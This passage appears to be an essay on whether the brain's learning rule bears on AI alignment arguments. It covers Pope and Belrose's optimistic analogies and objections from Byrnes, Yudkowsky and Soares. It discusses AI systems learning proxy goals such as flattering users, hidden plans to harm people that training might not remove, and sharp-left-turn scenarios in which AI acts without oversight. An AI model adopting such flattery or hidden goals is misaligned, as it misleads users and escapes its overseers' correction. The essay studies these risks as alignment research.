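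Pinchetti and colleagues cut the number of steps by starting closer to the settled state. They average the settled activities from the previous batch within each category and start the next images of that category from the average. Training was more accurate than with standard predictive coding and took up to five times fewer sequential multiplications, which brings the amount of computation near that of backpropagation. The method requires images to be labeled and sorted by category in advance, but animals don't see images labeled and sorted this way. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) describes a method that a brain might also use, in which the network learns to make a good first guess and settling only has to correct it.

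In a brain, settling takes time. Song and colleagues assumed that activity converges while the stimulus and its outcome are both still present, and their simulations usually needed about 60 steps to converge. They also describe a predictive coding network whose weights change throughout settling. Its earliest weight changes match those of backpropagation, and the changes become prospective as the activity approaches its settled state. The same circuit could therefore learn almost as backpropagation does from a brief event, but quite differently from a longer one.

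## Two optimistic arguments that depend on how people learn

Some writers who expect AI to turn out well base their arguments on the way people learn. The lifetime comparison relies on a likeness between brains and networks. Its proponents consider a person's upbringing the best model we have of a training run, and they find the results fairly reassuring. The precision argument relies on a difference. Parents cannot see or edit a child's synapses, while developers can compute a slope for every weight, so upbringing is a crude substitute for training. Quintin Pope, who works on AI alignment, has made both arguments.

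### The genome as code

Natural selection and deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from reward, both have two layers. An outer process edits an inner one. For example, a learning algorithm edits a program that plays Pac-Man, and selection edits the brain by way of the genome. The obvious way to line them up puts evolution beside gradient descent and the brain beside the trained network. Steven Byrnes lines them up differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*:

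| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running a Pac-Man player |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the Pac-Man player |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained Pac-Man player |

Evolution has no row in this table, because the engineers who write the code do its job.

Byrnes means the table as a forecast of how people will build a general AI. The comparison with evolution would fit a project with three features: an automated search finds the AI's inner workings, the search does nearly all of the design, and the AI can work out new problems unaided after the search stops. He can imagine projects with two of these features, but doesn't expect one with all three. His main reason is that automated search suits programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated for anyone to write by hand. An image classifier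 runs thousands of times a second and has to capture details such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm may run for weeks on a supercomputer, but it works by a few general principles that people can understand. He therefore expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves and leave it to learn the details.

Whatever learning rule the cortex uses, the genome contains the instructions for it, so the rule belongs in the top row.

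A change in AI could invalidate the table more easily than a discovery about brains could. Byrnes concedes that one could call GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a learning algorithm found by automated search, since its early layers learn things from its input and its later layers use them. The more a model's abilities come from this kind of learning, the more its training resembles evolution, which also produced a learner. Byrnes doesn't think this kind of learning is powerful enough to matter. In *Sharp left turn discourse: an opinionated review*, he judges that learning within a context window, the text a model can take into account at once, is far more limited than learning by changing weights.

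### Genome, connectome, activations

Pope adds a third level in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview. He divides every existing learner, animal or artificial, as follows:

| Level | What it does | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Configures the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the learner has learned | Connectome (the brain's pattern of synaptic connections) | Weights |
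| Bottom | Applies it to the present situation | Activations | Activations |

Pope grants that the genome wires some circuits directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat. It also influences a person's values through the reward circuitry, although he thinks people learn the values themselves during their lives.

Natural selection acts on the top level and hardly touches the middle one, since children don't inherit what their parents learned. Each person learns from scratch in the environment of the time, so a hunter-gatherer and a modern city-dweller are two training runs on different data. Pope thinks this undermines a common way of using the evolutionary example, which treats the ancestral environment as training and modern life as deployment, as if a single trained system had moved to a new setting. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more than one trained system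 changes when its surroundings do, so Pope expects the training-and-deployment comparison to make AI look less predictable than it is.

He applies this to ice cream, one of Yudkowsky's examples. Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt had more descendants, so selection favoured reward circuits that respond to those tastes. When a modern child eats ice cream, these circuits respond and make the child more likely to seek it out again. The child learns to like ice cream by being rewarded for eating it, rather than by generalizing unexpectedly from other foods. Pope concludes that AI developers shouldn't reward bad actions. He admits that this can be hard, because reinforcement learning often uses reward functions that are themselves learned, and even their developers don't know exactly what they reward.

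Pope also uses the levels to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly on an evolutionary timescale. Some people expect AI to make a similar jump, which they call the sharp left turn, and to leave behind the methods that had kept it safe. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

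2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates per person

Selection makes one update in the time a brain makes 1.2 billion. For most animals, death wipes out everything the brain's updates achieved, but people pass some of it on through culture. If only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than the genome. Pope concludes that human abilities took off because culture preserved some of the learning that death would otherwise have erased, and that AI developers don't waste computation in this way. They put most of it into one large training run, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and adjusting the code slightly.

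The calculation assumes that one update in a brain gathers about as much information as one generation of selection, though Pope thinks the brain's update probably gathers more. This comparison depends on the brain's learning rule, but the rule hardly affects the conclusion. Even if each brain update were a thousand times less effective than he assumes, culture would still be about a hundred times faster than selection.

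### How Pope weighs the evidence

Pope had already made the lifetime comparison in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). He argues that evolution affects a person's values only through the learning process and reward circuitry it built, so someone who knew both of these and the person's environment would learn nothing more about those values from knowing about evolution. He then gives five reasons to use human learning rather than evolution to predict how an AI's values will relate to its training.

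The main reason to compare AI training with human learning rather than evolution is that it resembles human learning more closely. Training changes an AI's weights directly, and experience changes a person's synapses directly, while selection can affect a person's thoughts only through the genome. The genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or even a present-day network, and the number of adjustable parts strongly affects how a network learns. These points hold however the brain assigns credit.

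He also argues that people supply more evidence than evolution does, because there are billions of them, each with a slightly different brain and upbringing, while our species evolved only once. This premise does depend on the brain's learning rule. Those billions of people share nearly the same genome, so they tell us a great deal about how different upbringings affect one design of learner, and much less about a learner of another design. If the cortex follows something close to the gradient, an AI is more plausibly the same kind of learner, and the evidence from billions of people applies to it directly. If not, those people look more like a single well-studied example of a different kind of learner.

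Pope uses his next two reasons to answer the objection that human minds are a tiny sample of possible minds. He agrees, but says that evolution is an even smaller sample, and one that nobody can observe. We don't know exactly which pressures acted on our ancestors or which of them made us so intelligent, whereas researchers can watch children learn and run experiments on how they do it. Neither point depends on the brain's learning rule.

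Pope's last reason is that selection could not have made people care about inclusive genetic fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so people didn't differ in how much they cared about it, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary. By contrast, Pope expects an AI to have some concept of human values while it is still being trained. He quotes Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, who argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that credit assignment identifies as having led to the reward, so a person who never thinks about fitness can't come to value it.

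Turner's account requires the brain to identify, at least roughly, which thoughts preceded a reward, but it doesn't require a gradient. A single reward signal sent to the whole brain could be enough if it strengthened only recently active synapses. This would be less accurate than using a gradient and would sometimes reinforce thoughts that merely happened to be present, but it still could not reinforce a thought the person never had.

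Pope put rough numbers on all this, which he described as not very deeply considered:

- about 60% of the weight on human learning
- about 4% on evolution
- about 36% on everything else, including economics, politics, game theory, microbial ecology and results in machine learning

Human learning therefore counted fifteen times as much as evolution. In a later note he wrote that he had learned more about inductive biases and deep learning theory, and had moved a good deal of weight to current results in machine learning. He gave no new numbers, so the 60% is a poor guide to what he now thinks. The brain also matters less to his position after this change, since experiments on networks show how networks generalise without any comparison to biology.

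Pope argues that a person's values have a lot in common with what that person has found rewarding, so someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without dogs, even after becoming very powerful. He doesn't claim that people simply pursue reward, or that the human example makes AI alignment easy.

### When the learning rule would matter

Pope thinks brains and AI have more in common than storing what they learn in connections. In *My Objections*, he writes that both build a model of their environment mostly by predicting it, then use a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning to direct that model towards useful ends. This claim is about what the two systems learn from, and it could be true under any of the accounts of the cortex in the preceding sections, because predictive coding and backpropagation can both train a network to predict the next sight or sound. It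 would be in doubt only if the brain turned out not to learn by correcting its predictions at all.

He also expects an AI's data to affect its mind more than the details of its learning process, including its architecture and how its weights are updated. If he is right, a brain that settles its activity first should end up with much the same values as one that follows the gradient, given the same life. The lifetime comparison is weaker if he is wrong.

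Comparisons between species give some support to the view that rewards matter more than the learning rule. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the parts of the brain that do most of the learning have largely the same structure in people and squirrels, but the innate reward signals differ. People learn social deception, while squirrels learn to bury nuts. The two species also have different bodies and lives, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewards. But both species probably use the same learning rule, so the rule is unlikely to explain why they learn different things.

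### Steering by exact gradients

Belrose and Pope make the precision argument in *AI Is Easy to Control*, published in November 2023 on their website, AI Optimists. They put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%. Byrnes quotes the main passages in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

The essay starts with child-rearing. Parents and teachers can't read a child's synapses or work out which ones to change, so they rely on examples, rewards and punishments. These methods work surprisingly well, since most people absorb their culture's values and treat others fairly well. But they are unreliable, and children sometimes do the opposite of what adults tell them. Belrose and Pope argue that if someone could observe and modify a whole brain, an optimisation algorithm could calculate exactly which synapses to change to produce the behaviour they wanted.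 Developers already have that kind of access to an AI, so if crude methods work tolerably on people, much better methods should work well on AI.

They also think gradient descent would tend to remove a hidden plan to harm people, because the network could put the same circuitry to better use. The arithmetic of backpropagation shows how this could happen. Take a hidden unit that plays a part in the plan. Its activity is 1, and it has a weight of 0 to an output that is currently too low by 0.5. Its slope follows from the same rule as for the bear's output weights:

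slope = −0.5 × 1 = −0.5

With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight rises from 0 to 0.15, and the unit starts to contribute to the output. At the next step the unit's incoming weights also have a slope, so training begins to reshape the unit to suit the output, regardless of its earlier function.

But if the output had already been right, the difference and every slope would have been 0, and the plan would not have changed. The pressure on a hidden plan therefore depends on how much error is left and on whether changing the plan's circuitry is an easy way to reduce it. A language model always has some error left, since nobody can predict text perfectly, so the pressure is probably real. The essay's argument doesn't establish how strong the pressure is, or whether training would dismantle the plan or work around it.

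The precision argument combines several claims, and they don't all depend on the brain in the same way.

- **Crude shaping works on people.** This doesn't depend on the brain's learning rule. It does depend on whether upbringing deserves the credit for how people turn out.
- **Developers have better access.** They can read every weight, choose all of the data and the loss function, and restart from a saved copy. This would be just as true if the cortex ran backpropagation exactly, because parents would still have no way to set its targets.
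- **Gradients assign credit more exactly than brains do.** This is the one claim that needs the brain to be unlike backpropagation.
- **Gradient descent would dismantle a hidden plan.** This is a claim about AI, but people make a natural test case for it, and they are a better test the closer their brains come to following a gradient.

Byrnes accepts much of the point about access, agreeing that developers can see billions of weights and run gradient descent on them, while neuroscientists can't measure every neuron in a mouse at once or run gradient descent on its brain. But he adds that seeing the weights is a long way from understanding them. A satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitches to the left could probably explain the fault quite soon. In *Quick takes on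 “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares of MIRI raises a different worry about access, that developers can retrain an AI after a mistake only if they survive it.

### Byrnes's objections and Belrose's reply

Byrnes's most direct challenge to the precision argument is that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the millions of thoughts they have in that time don't necessarily erase it. If learning reliably removed unused motives, such a desire shouldn't last.

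His tentative explanation is that the brain edits desires with a cruder tool than gradient descent. He models the brain as an actor-critic system, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going. The estimates improve through temporal-difference learning. Leaving out a discount for delay, the error it uses is

error = reward now + new estimate of what is to come − previous estimate

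Suppose someone expects an evening out to be worth 5. An hour later, it has brought no pleasure and the rest looks worth only 3. The error is 0 + 3 − 5 = −2, and the brain lowers its estimate of evenings like this one. The error, a single number, carries no information about which of the person's many wants led them to expect too much.

Engineers routinely use temporal-difference learning and backpropagation together, so this objection doesn't quite set one against the other. The temporal difference supplies the error, and backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to it. If the brain did the same, its desires could be hard to edit even though it assigned credit very accurately, because the signal it learns from would be coarse. Byrnes could therefore be right about secret desires whether or not the cortex approximates backpropagation, and an AI that learned mainly from a single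 reward number would have the same difficulty.

Belrose answered the objection in the discussion under *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*. She asked why anyone should expect the reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how we know that it isn't doing so. Her answer removes the objection but somewhat weakens the essay's argument. A desire that never affects what a person does may never be penalized, so its survival tells us little about how well the brain learns. The same reasoning applies to an AI with a goal that never affects its outputs. Training would have to remove that goal indirectly, through competition for its circuitry, and people's secret desires suggest that this competition can be slow.

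Byrnes also objects to the claim that crude shaping works on people. He thinks children grow into kind and productive adults mostly because innate drives make them want to fit in, imitate others and care about them. He finds it nearly as odd to credit parents with shaping their children's characters as to credit them with their children's four-chambered hearts. He grants that parents can do serious damage, for example by isolating or malnourishing a child. If he is right, the success of human upbringing is evidence about our drives, and we can infer little from it about how rewards and punishments would affect a learner without them.

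Belrose and Pope point out that innate drives are simple compared with a large network. Byrnes replies that a simple solution doesn't help while nobody knows what it is. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code to write out. He also doesn't think developers are already copying them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an AI's answers and a reward function learns to predict their ratings, so the function approximates what adults prefer. Adult preferences are very different from innate drives, just as an adult's sense of humour is very different from whatever makes a baby laugh.

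Other commenters disagreed about how much this matters. Kaj Sotala suggested that if the drives are simple, researchers who can experiment on an AI and look inside it should need less trial and error to reproduce them. Seth Herd agreed that the genetic recipe is probably short, but noted that it evolved to work in an ordinary human life and doubted that it would produce the same result in a very different training process. His doubt also applies to comparing AI training with a human lifetime, because an AI's training data and rewards differ from a child's, whatever learning rule the cortex uses.

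### Learning while thinking

Byrnes thinks the largest difference between people and language models is that brains keep learning while they think. A person given a hard scientific question may stare into space for ten minutes before answering. What they work out in the first five minutes changes their synapses, and they couldn't do the next five minutes of thinking without those changes. A language model, as Byrnes describes it, can build on what it has written so far, but its weights stay fixed while it works on a question.

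Reward also plays a different role in people than in language models. A language model first learns to predict human text, and its output is the text it predicts. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and, in his view, changes its inclinations only a little. A person who watches someone else learns to predict sights and sounds, but can't turn those predictions straight into movements of their own arms and mouth. People imitate each other because they want to, and they want to because of their history of reward. So even if the brain's synapses changed exactly as backpropagation would change them, prediction followed by reinforcement, which Pope finds in both, could lead to different motives in people and in language models.

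Belrose sees no safety problem in any of these differences. She says the argument doesn't rely on AI resembling a language model and holds for any AI whose internals developers optimise directly. If an AI keeps learning after its release, she says, developers can let it learn in test environments and watch what happens. She concedes that such learning is less stable, but expects the instability to hurt an AI's abilities as well as its alignment, so developers would notice.

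Byrnes had objected that each of these tests would go out of date as soon as the AI learned something new, even from reading a newspaper. Sotala thought this was too strong, because most of what an adult thinks and does stays the same from day to day. If someone had spent a year observing and experimenting on his mind, their predictions wouldn't become useless when he read a newspaper. Byrnes agreed about newspapers but said the relevant question is whether values can change over years. He imagined a world in which anyone could clone an adult. Employers would often choose a capable generalist who could learn the job, because no catalogue of people to clone could include a ready-made expert in every combination of skills that a start-up founder needs. He expects the same of AI, so he expects it to learn a great deal after the tests are over.

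Whether Byrnes is right depends on how future AI learns after release, which experiments on the cortex can't tell us. But the exchange does limit both optimistic arguments. If AI keeps its weights fixed after training, anyone making the lifetime comparison has to explain why an AI that has stopped learning should resemble people, who never stop. If AI goes on learning as people do, the lifetime comparison fits better, but developers have less control over what the AI learns from, and that control is one of the advantages the precision argument relies on.

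### Four combinations

The table sets each argument against each possible finding about the brain.

| | The brain comes close to backpropagation | The brain assigns credit in another way |
|---|---|---|
| **Lifetime comparison** | Stronger: people and AI would be alike in what changes and in how it changes | Mostly intact: experience still changes synapses and weights directly. It weakens if the rule affects which values form |
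| **Precision argument** | Weaker: exact gradients would no longer set AI apart. Developers' access and choice of targets would | Depends on the rule: stronger if the brain's is cruder, perhaps weaker if it is better at sparing what is already right |

How much a gradient-like cortex would narrow the contrast depends on the angle between its learning steps and the gradient step. For very small steps of a given length, the reduction in error is proportional to the cosine of that angle. In the bear's network, the update after settling was 23° away from backpropagation's. The cosine of 23° is 0.92, so the update would reduce the error 92% as much as a backpropagation step of the same length. At 85°, it would reduce the error only about 9% as much. AI training therefore has little advantage in precision if the cortex works at angles near 23°, but a large one if it works at angles near 85°.

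The bottom right cell supports the precision argument less than it may seem to. With an exact gradient, a developer knows how the error responds to each weight, but can't necessarily change one behaviour without affecting others. Backpropagation disturbed the bear's expectation of the smell, while settling largely preserved it. If the cortex settles its activity before changing its weights, it makes more precise changes than backpropagation on some tasks, even though it doesn't follow the gradient of the error. Belrose and Pope would need to show that exact gradients produce exact changes in behaviour.

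Anyone who holds both arguments, as Pope does, can make them consistent by basing the precision argument on access alone. That version remains valid regardless of what we discover about the cortex, but it depends entirely on the choice of reward. Accurate credit assignment helps a network learn whatever its developers reward, including what they reward by mistake.

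## The case that evolution remains a fair comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection. In chapter 4 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use evolution to illustrate the broader claim that adjusting a mind until its behaviour scores well is likely to produce one that wants proxies, meaning things that went along with a good score during training. They expect this even of methods with no parallel in biology, so showing that AI training works differently from evolution doesn't refute their claim.

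### Squirrels and flattery

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the claim with squirrels. To store nuts for the sake of having descendants, a squirrel would have to understand how winter, hunger and mating are connected. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before they had brains capable of that, so selection favoured a simple urge to bury nuts. Similarly, human genes could easily connect a sugar sensor to an existing reward system, but connecting the concept of nutrition to that system would have been much harder.

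Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also favours whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. Suppose a network rates possible replies to a user, and two of its internal signals are "this helps" and "this pleases". In every training example the right rating is 1 and both signals are on, but pleasing is easier to detect, so that signal has an activity of 2 and the other an activity of 1. Both weights start at 0. Pleasing has twice the activity, so its weight grows twice as fast. Training stops when the rating is correct, with weights of 0.2 on helping and 0.4 on pleasing:

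rating = 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1

If the truth is later unwelcome, an honest reply gets 0.2 and a flattering one gets 0.8. This happens even though the gradient was exact at every step, because the training examples did not distinguish helping from pleasing.

The supplement cites the flattery of current chatbots, which has fed some users' psychosis, as a real case. This shows that proxies occur, but it doesn't favour the pessimists' account over Pope's. People rated flattering answers highly, so a system that learned exactly what its trainers rewarded would flatter. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* adds that trainers can penalise a bad habit when they see it, while evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. In the example, adding honest but unwelcome replies with a target of 1 and empty flattery with a target of 0 would move the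 two weights to 1 and 0.

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia, turns this into a general disagreement. Simplicia argues that selection depends only on which genes spread, whereas developers can supply billions of examples of what they want, which leaves far less room for odd solutions. Doomimir replies that training selects for seeming good to the trainers. Both points apply to the example above, because extra examples correct the weights only if somebody has noticed that pleasing people isn't always the same as helping them.

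As Pope stresses, a chatbot, unlike a squirrel, already has some concept of what its trainers want when it receives a reward. This weakens one reason to expect it to learn proxies for their goal, but ambiguous training examples would still be a problem even for a learner that understood every concept involved.

### A small genome and a large network

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe the differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes. Selection can add only a few bits to it per generation, while gradient descent computes a slope for every parameter from every batch of text.

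They think this difference makes AI less likely to turn out kind. Early humans did better if they seemed like good friends. A small genome has no room for a full guide to when a lie is safe, and our ancestors had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work that out. Genes that produced real friendship were a simple solution. A network trained by gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it needs that solution less. They don't expect a simulated hunter-gatherer world to fix this, because a different optimiser in the same environment would find different solutions.

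This reasoning uses evolution selectively. The mismatch between human wants and fitness is supposed to carry over to AI, but human kindness is supposed to depend on details of natural selection that AI training lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares can defend treating the two differently by saying that a mismatch can take countless forms, while kindness is one specific result. That defence rests on how many goals are compatible with the training, and evolution only illustrates it. Simplicia replies in *The Standard Analogy* that neural networks favour simple functions, so counting the compatible goals doesn't tell us which one training will find.

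### Yudkowsky on how brains learn

Yudkowsky has also made a claim about the brain that bears directly on the lifetime comparison. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked him why an AI punished for stealing wouldn't learn "don't steal", as most children do, instead of "don't get caught stealing".

Yudkowsky answered with an example about fur. Some animals grow thicker coats in cold weather, but the cold doesn't contain instructions for making a coat. An animal that does this needs more innate machinery than one that always grows the same coat. He thinks upbringing similarly activates moral responses that humans already have the parts for, and that an AI lacks those parts.

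He estimated how much innate machinery there could be. If 90% of the genome is junk and 10% of the remainder concerns the wiring of the brain, then

750 MB × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5 MB

That is 60 million bits for a brain with 100 trillion synapses, or one bit for every 1.7 million synapses. The rest has to come from learning, which he says uses algorithms that "learn faster than evolution or gradient descent".

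He offered no evidence for the remark in that exchange, though it is plausible if "faster" means learning more from each experience. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day for 20 years would have encountered about 220 million words, while large language models train on trillions. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because a person also receives a lot of information through sight, touch and hearing. A brain might also learn quickly because its innate wiring gives it a good start, even if its synapses follow something close to the gradient. So the speed of human learning doesn't by itself show that the cortex uses a different rule.

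If Yudkowsky is right about the algorithms, the lifetime comparison is somewhat weaker. The precision argument is too, since gradient descent would no longer be the best way we know of to change connections in response to experience. But a rule that learns faster doesn't necessarily lead to better goals, and it could fix a proxy goal in place sooner.

Pope holds a similar view of the brain. In a comment under Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he says the brain minimises its prediction errors by a local process that does not use gradients. From this he infers that other update rules can compete with gradient descent, at least in brain-like networks, and that some designs need far less data than GPT-4 did. Two people on opposite sides of the AI dispute therefore agree that the brain does not do gradient descent, so their disagreement about AI must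 have another source.

One possible source of disagreement is how much of the human mind is innate. Answering CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, and that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to a school of psychology that gives learning a smaller role. Yudkowsky's evidence for innate parts includes the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. They do badly when the rule is about letters and numbers but well when it is about cheating, such as drinking under age. The usual explanation is that people have innate cheater detectors.

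In the discussion under *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a commenter gave the task to OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The model got the standard version wrong all ten times, but it got nine out of ten right when the rule was about keeping hands off a hot stove. Nobody had built a cheater detector into the model, and the stove rule has nothing to do with cheating. Ten tries with one model aren't enough to establish how people do the task, but they show that familiar content can produce the same pattern.

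Other commenters asked why programmers couldn't write the 7.5 megabytes themselves, since they already write learning rules, wiring plans and reward functions. Yudkowsky had told Alexander that no loss function with gradient descent would produce anything like a person with an evolved brain and a childhood. His objection is to expecting such wiring to emerge from training, and it doesn't rule out engineers building the wiring in beforehand. But they would need to know what to write, and neuroscientists can't yet explain how genes build empathy.

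### People do not pursue their own reward signal

A pessimist can also drop evolution and argue from human learning alone, as Byrnes does. He expects aligning AI to be very hard, yet *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) lists the evolution analogy among his three main disagreements with Yudkowsky.

Reward circuitry trains a person throughout life, but people rarely want the reward signal for its own sake. Someone may find rich food rewarding and still take an appetite suppressant because they care more about their health. Many people would refuse a device that stimulated their reward circuits all day. If reward training doesn't make people pursue reward, it may not make an AI pursue reward either, and its developers would then have to work out what it pursues instead.

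Pope grants this in his comment to Mowshowitz, where he says it is false that agents trained on reward simply do what their training reinforced, though he considers the idea closer to the truth than most of his opponents think. He still expects people's values to track what they found rewarding, so the pessimist has to show that the match is too loose for safety.

Byrnes tries to show this with a thought experiment. A designer called Ev creates human beings on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have as many descendants as possible. Unlike evolution, she can think ahead. She gives people a powerful learning algorithm and writes their innate drives herself, including an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food that depends on hunger. She watches her first humans, adjusts the settings, and then leaves them alone until the present day.

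Byrnes imagines a designer of humans, Ev, who stands for AI programmers. A human lifetime stands for a training run, and the 100,000 years after she designs humans stand for a period in which AIs act and invent things without detailed human approval. Each drive made sense when Ev designed it, but the results would surprise her. People have strong feelings about tattoos and the position of Jupiter. They explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house, and they take drugs to change the appetite and attention she gave them.

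The example avoids two of the critics' objections, that evolution cannot plan and that it acts on the wrong layer, because Ev is intelligent and writes the reward function directly. The example also does not depend on whether the cortex uses backpropagation.

Pope could still explain much of what happened. A liking for ice cream comes from the drive for sweetness, and a video game satisfies the drive to explore. Similarly, Simplicia argues in *The Standard Analogy* that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that later humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. Ev could have predicted those wants too, but predicting them wouldn't have achieved what she designed people for, because people can satisfy them without having many descendants. Her biggest mistake was to stop supervising, and developers who kept watching and correcting would be better placed.

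### Selective breeding

Breeding works on genomes, as natural selection does, but a breeder chooses the criterion and the environment, as an AI developer does. For this reason, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers breeding a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. He thinks people bred to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, would quite likely remain so across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he expects it to fail only at abilities far beyond those of humans today.

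Dogs give this view some support. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing human faces raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Selection acts on behaviour indirectly, through the genome and a lifetime of learning, but it can still shape how an animal behaves towards people if breeders select for that behaviour.

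Doomimir cites two failures of selective breeding. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate larvae instead of having fewer young. When farmers selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia answers that these breeders hadn't thought about what they were selecting for. A hen's egg count depended partly on how well she competed with the other hens, so bullying raised it.

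A member of MIRI's staff objects that breeders control only the traits they monitor. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can hardly distinguish orange from green, so selection for hiding from deer didn't make them hard for humans to see. Breeding pugs and bulldogs for flat faces gave them unintended breathing problems. Dog breeders also began with a familiar animal, whereas an AI could vary in far more ways that nobody is checking.

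Gradient descent gives developers more control than breeding does, because they can specify billions of correct outputs and don't have to wait for useful mutations. But like breeders, they miss traits that never affect the score. Breeding also provides little evidence about animals that could outwit their breeders. A superhumanly intelligent dog that loved its owners might still prefer to replace them with better owners.

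### Sudden gains in ability

Pope attributed humanity's sudden rise in ability to culture and concluded that evolution is no guide to sudden gains in AI. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, doubts that this makes evolution irrelevant. Pope accepts that AI could still advance quickly by doing AI research or gathering its own training data. Mowshowitz compares AIs doing AI research to people working out how to teach other people, and AIs gathering data to culture. Many copies of a capable researcher, working at machine speed, could accelerate progress by orders of magnitude.

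He adds that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years and people mostly pursued genetic fitness, we would surely be less worried about AI, so what we observe instead must count as some evidence for worry. Pope replies that evidence depends on how likely the observation was under each hypothesis. Suppose that before looking at human history, someone gives a 20% chance to the idea that optimisation generally produces sudden jumps, and that under this idea the human jump was certain.

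| Chance of the human jump if there is no general tendency | Resulting belief in a general tendency |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 100% | 20% |

Pope thinks the last row is right, because the way evolution works made the jump nearly inevitable whether or not optimisers in general produce such jumps. Mowshowitz's counterfactual is a good reason to doubt a figure of exactly 100%. But if Pope is roughly right about culture, the figure is high and the human example should change our views only a little. In that case, the better argument for sudden gains in AI is the direct one about AIs doing research, which doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

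Pope also distinguishes a fast rise in ability from the sharp left turn, in which safety methods fail as well. Mowshowitz replies that if each generation of people is a fresh system trained on new data, as Pope says, then values depend heavily on the details of training, and developers keep changing those details as they build more capable models. Pope finds this worry baffling, since he can't see where else an AI's values would come from.

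### Reasoning models as an inner level

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares training to evolution, and inference, when the trained model is used, to a human lifetime. gibipara92 (2021) also denies that gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime. If they are right, it is less puzzling that networks need so much more data than people, because evolution drew on the experience of all our ancestors.

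Language models do learn during use, although their weights stay the same. If a prompt defines a few invented words, a model can use them correctly for the rest of the conversation. Early models could do little with this ability. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four serial steps each, or roughly 500 serial steps for every token (a piece of a word). Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, write long chains of intermediate text and build on them. A chain of 10,000 tokens allows about 5 million serial steps, and current agents can work on a single task for hours.

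Pope wrote that to reproduce evolution's sharp left turn by the same mechanism, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner learner whose objective didn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Reasoning models only partly meet these conditions.

They come closest on supervision, because the model can find a method and correct itself during a long chain without anyone intervening, and its weights change only afterwards. They are further away on optimisation power. If each token counts as one inner step, a 10,000-token chain has 10,000 inner steps per outer update, about 120,000 times fewer than the 1.2 billion updates Pope assigned to a human generation. This ratio is rough because a token is not equivalent to a brain update.

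The outer process also has access to what happened inside the chain. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the weights by

change in weights = (learning rate) × (reward − average reward) × (slope of the log-probability of the chain)

A reinforcement learning update covers every token the model wrote, so it can make specific reasoning more likely in future. Natural selection has no comparable way to write a parent's discoveries into a child's genome. But the reward is often a single number for the whole chain of reasoning, so the update credits individual steps only coarsely.

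Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and half succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A necessary step appears in all 50 successes and no failures, while a verbal habit appears in 30 successes and 20 failures. Training reinforces the habit a fifth as strongly as the necessary step. If the habit's link to success was a coincidence, more attempts will cancel out the effect. If the habit does correlate with success, training keeps reinforcing it, even when it contributes nothing. A proxy could form this way even in a network that computes every gradient exactly.

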